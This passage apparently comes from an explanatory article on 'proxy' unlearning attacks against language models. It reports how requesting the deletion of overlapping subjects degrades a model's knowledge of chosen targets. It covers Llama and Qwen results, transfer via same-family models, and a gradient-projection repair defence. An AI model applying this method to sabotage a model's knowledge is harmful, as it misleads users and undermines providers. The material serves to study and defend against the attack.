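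A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored three answers about each subject as 0, 0.5 or 1. The answers covered what the subject is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it. The experiment included only subjects for which the original model scored at least 0.5 on every question. The table shows the average score for the targets.

| Model | Targets | Before | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
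|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | General | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.485 |
| Llama | Medical | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.442 |
| Llama | Social | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.314 |
| Qwen | General | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.685 |
| Qwen | Medical | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.567 |
| Qwen | Social | 0.899 | 0.623 | 0.626 |

The largest fall was from 0.850 to 0.281. Across all twelve tests, scores fell by an average of 0.331 on the targets and 0.082 on unrelated subjects. When the researchers instead requested the deletion of the same number of randomly chosen subjects, scores on the targets fell by only 0.052.

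In seven of the twelve tests, the targets ended up scoring lower than the proxies the model was supposed to unlearn. Damage from several proxies may add up when they all overlap with the same target. In a separate test on Llama with social targets, one proxy lowered the target's score by 0.117 and sixteen lowered it by 0.417. On Qwen, using more than one proxy made almost no difference.

Some of the damaged answers were obvious nonsense, such as when Llama was asked about Nintendo and kept repeating the word "known". Others were fluent but wrong, describing Australia as a science fiction film and Italian as a programming language. The original model had refused to help a spammer describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider, but the damaged one agreed and cited the Wii Balance Board as evidence. These examples come from single runs, but they suggest that an attacker can make a model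 wrong about a subject but can't choose what it says instead.

The results on Qwen are weaker. For general facts, gradient ascent lowered scores on the targets by 0.145 and on unrelated subjects by 0.077, so the damage was not very selective. Unlearning the proxies also worked poorly on Qwen, where their scores fell from about 0.82 to 0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 to 0.40 on Llama. More thorough unlearning might therefore have harmed Qwen's targets more.

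A test on Llama supports this explanation. With gradient ascent, one pass through the forget set lowered the targets by 0.066 and the proxies by 0.033, while eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800. A provider could protect the target by unlearning less thoroughly, but then it would not remove what the requester asked it to.

### Attacking through a related model

An outsider usually can't inspect a commercial model's internals. Li and colleagues therefore also used a smaller and a larger Qwen model to choose proxies, then requested that those proxies be removed from Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how far the targets' scores fell.

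| Targets and method | Chosen on the same model | Chosen on the 3B model | Chosen on the 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, gradient ascent | 0.145 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| General, NPO | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| Medical, gradient ascent | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Medical, NPO | 0.358 | 0.090 | 0.288 |
| Social, gradient ascent | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.243 |
| Social, NPO | 0.273 | 0.112 | 0.232 |

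The larger stand-in worked nearly as well as direct access. With the smaller one, targets fell by 0.12 on average and unrelated subjects by 0.05. All three models belong to the same family, so an attacker facing a proprietary model would need an openly available model from its family. The researchers did not test whether proxies chosen on a Llama model would work on Qwen.

### Does overlap cause the damage?

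The comparison with random requests suggests that overlap matters, but the random and proxy requests were matched only in size. If the model unlearned the random subjects less thoroughly than the proxies, that could explain some of the difference.

Other researchers have found the same pattern without attempting an attack. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how far each retained fact lay from the forget set in the model's representations, and found that the closest facts were damaged most. *GONE* (2026) also found that similarity predicts the damage, although its unlearning method, which specifically protects similar facts, kept the total damage small.

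A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to a different degree in each, and then made every model unlearn biology. With two of the unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of biology forgotten. With a third, they lost only slightly less. The models had only 254 million parameters, and the training used to separate biology may also have changed them in other ways.

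The attack may work less well on larger models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that when a model packs many concepts together, doubling the number of dimensions in its representations halves their average squared overlap. But an attacker looks for unusually close pairs, and Hu and colleagues found that some pairs continued to overlap as models grew, even in models with different designs and training data.

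### Checking requests and repairing the model

Li and colleagues propose a defence that accepts every legitimate request but repairs the damage afterwards. The provider keeps a list of protected subjects and compares each request with it, using the same similarity measure as the attacker. It then unlearns the requested subjects as usual.

Next, the provider retrains the model on the protected subjects that the comparison flagged. Because they overlap with the proxies, ordinary retraining would bring the proxies back too. The defence therefore pushes the two sets of representations apart and keeps raising the model's error on the proxies. It also removes from each update the part that would restore them:

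g_new = g_V − max(0, (g_V · g_U) ÷ ‖g_U‖²) × g_U

g_V is the gradient for the protected subject and g_U the gradient for the proxy. If g_V is (3, 4) and g_U is (2, 0), the fraction is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the software subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The remaining update still helps the protected subject but has no component in the proxy's direction. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the fraction is negative and the update stays as it was.

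The table gives average scores over the three datasets and two unlearning methods.

| Model | Subjects | Before | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Targets | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama | Proxies | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama | Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Targets | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Proxies | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | Unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

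The repair restored most of the targets' scores, but on Llama it also brought back part of what the requester wanted removed. In the worst case, for general facts with NPO, unlearning had lowered the proxies' score from 0.830 to 0.294, and the repair raised it to 0.585, undoing more than half of the requested removal. Someone with a legal right to erasure could reasonably object, especially if their request was honest and only happened to overlap with a protected subject.

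In every test, the protected list was the whole dataset the targets came from, so it included every target. A real provider would have to decide in advance what to protect, and would probably include Australia but leave out a local charity. The defence does not protect targets missing from the list.

A simpler check is to question the model about the protected subjects after unlearning. On Llama with NPO, asking only what each subject was missed 25% to 35% of the targets that the similarity measure had flagged, depending on the dataset. Asking all three questions missed 5% to 18%. Some of the missed targets may not have been damaged, because a flag means only that a subject is at risk. Repairs guided by this check restored the targets about as well as repairs guided by the similarity measure, but brought back more of the proxies.

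Other defences would change the unlearning method. Xu, Qu and colleagues trained the model more often on the retained facts closest to those being deleted than on the other retained facts. This raised its score on related facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The model had scored 87.6 before unlearning, so most of the damage remained.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that when an ordinary update made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the model also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Their method removes from each update the representations that many texts share. When they used it to unlearn hazardous facts from Llama 3.1 8B, it did about a thirtieth as much general damage as the other methods they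 tested. The method looks for shared representations in the forget set itself, so it might spare whatever sixteen proxies have in common with their target, but a single proxy would not reveal such a pattern. Nobody appears to have tested the method against a proxy attack.

### What the attack requires

The experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the automated judge came from the same family as one of them. A second measure, the probability a model assigned to its original answers, does not depend on the judge and generally showed the same damage. Neither measure covers skills such as mathematics or programming, which the researchers deliberately left out.

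The attack also needs a provider that unlearns whole subjects on request, and no major provider is known to do so. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a service that would, and a proxy attacker could use it easily because a request requires only a name. The provider can build a set of neighbouring subjects to help limit the deletion to the requested subject. If it chose them by meaning, it could miss targets whose overlap with the requested subject has no obvious explanation.

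Retraining from scratch would probably defeat the attack, because the documents about the target would stay in the training data. It would fail only if the provider also deleted many documents that mention both the target and a proxy.

The least realistic assumption is that one person may ask for the removal of any of 100,000 subjects. Private individuals making legal erasure requests can normally ask only about themselves, and they are unlikely to overlap with a chosen target. With a pool of 10,000 removable subjects, the researchers still found proxies for 63 social targets and 273 medical ones, compared with 86 and 1,069 for the pool of 100,000. A film studio or publisher with rights to thousands of titles could have a pool approaching 10,000 if a provider let rights holders remove a model's knowledge of their works.
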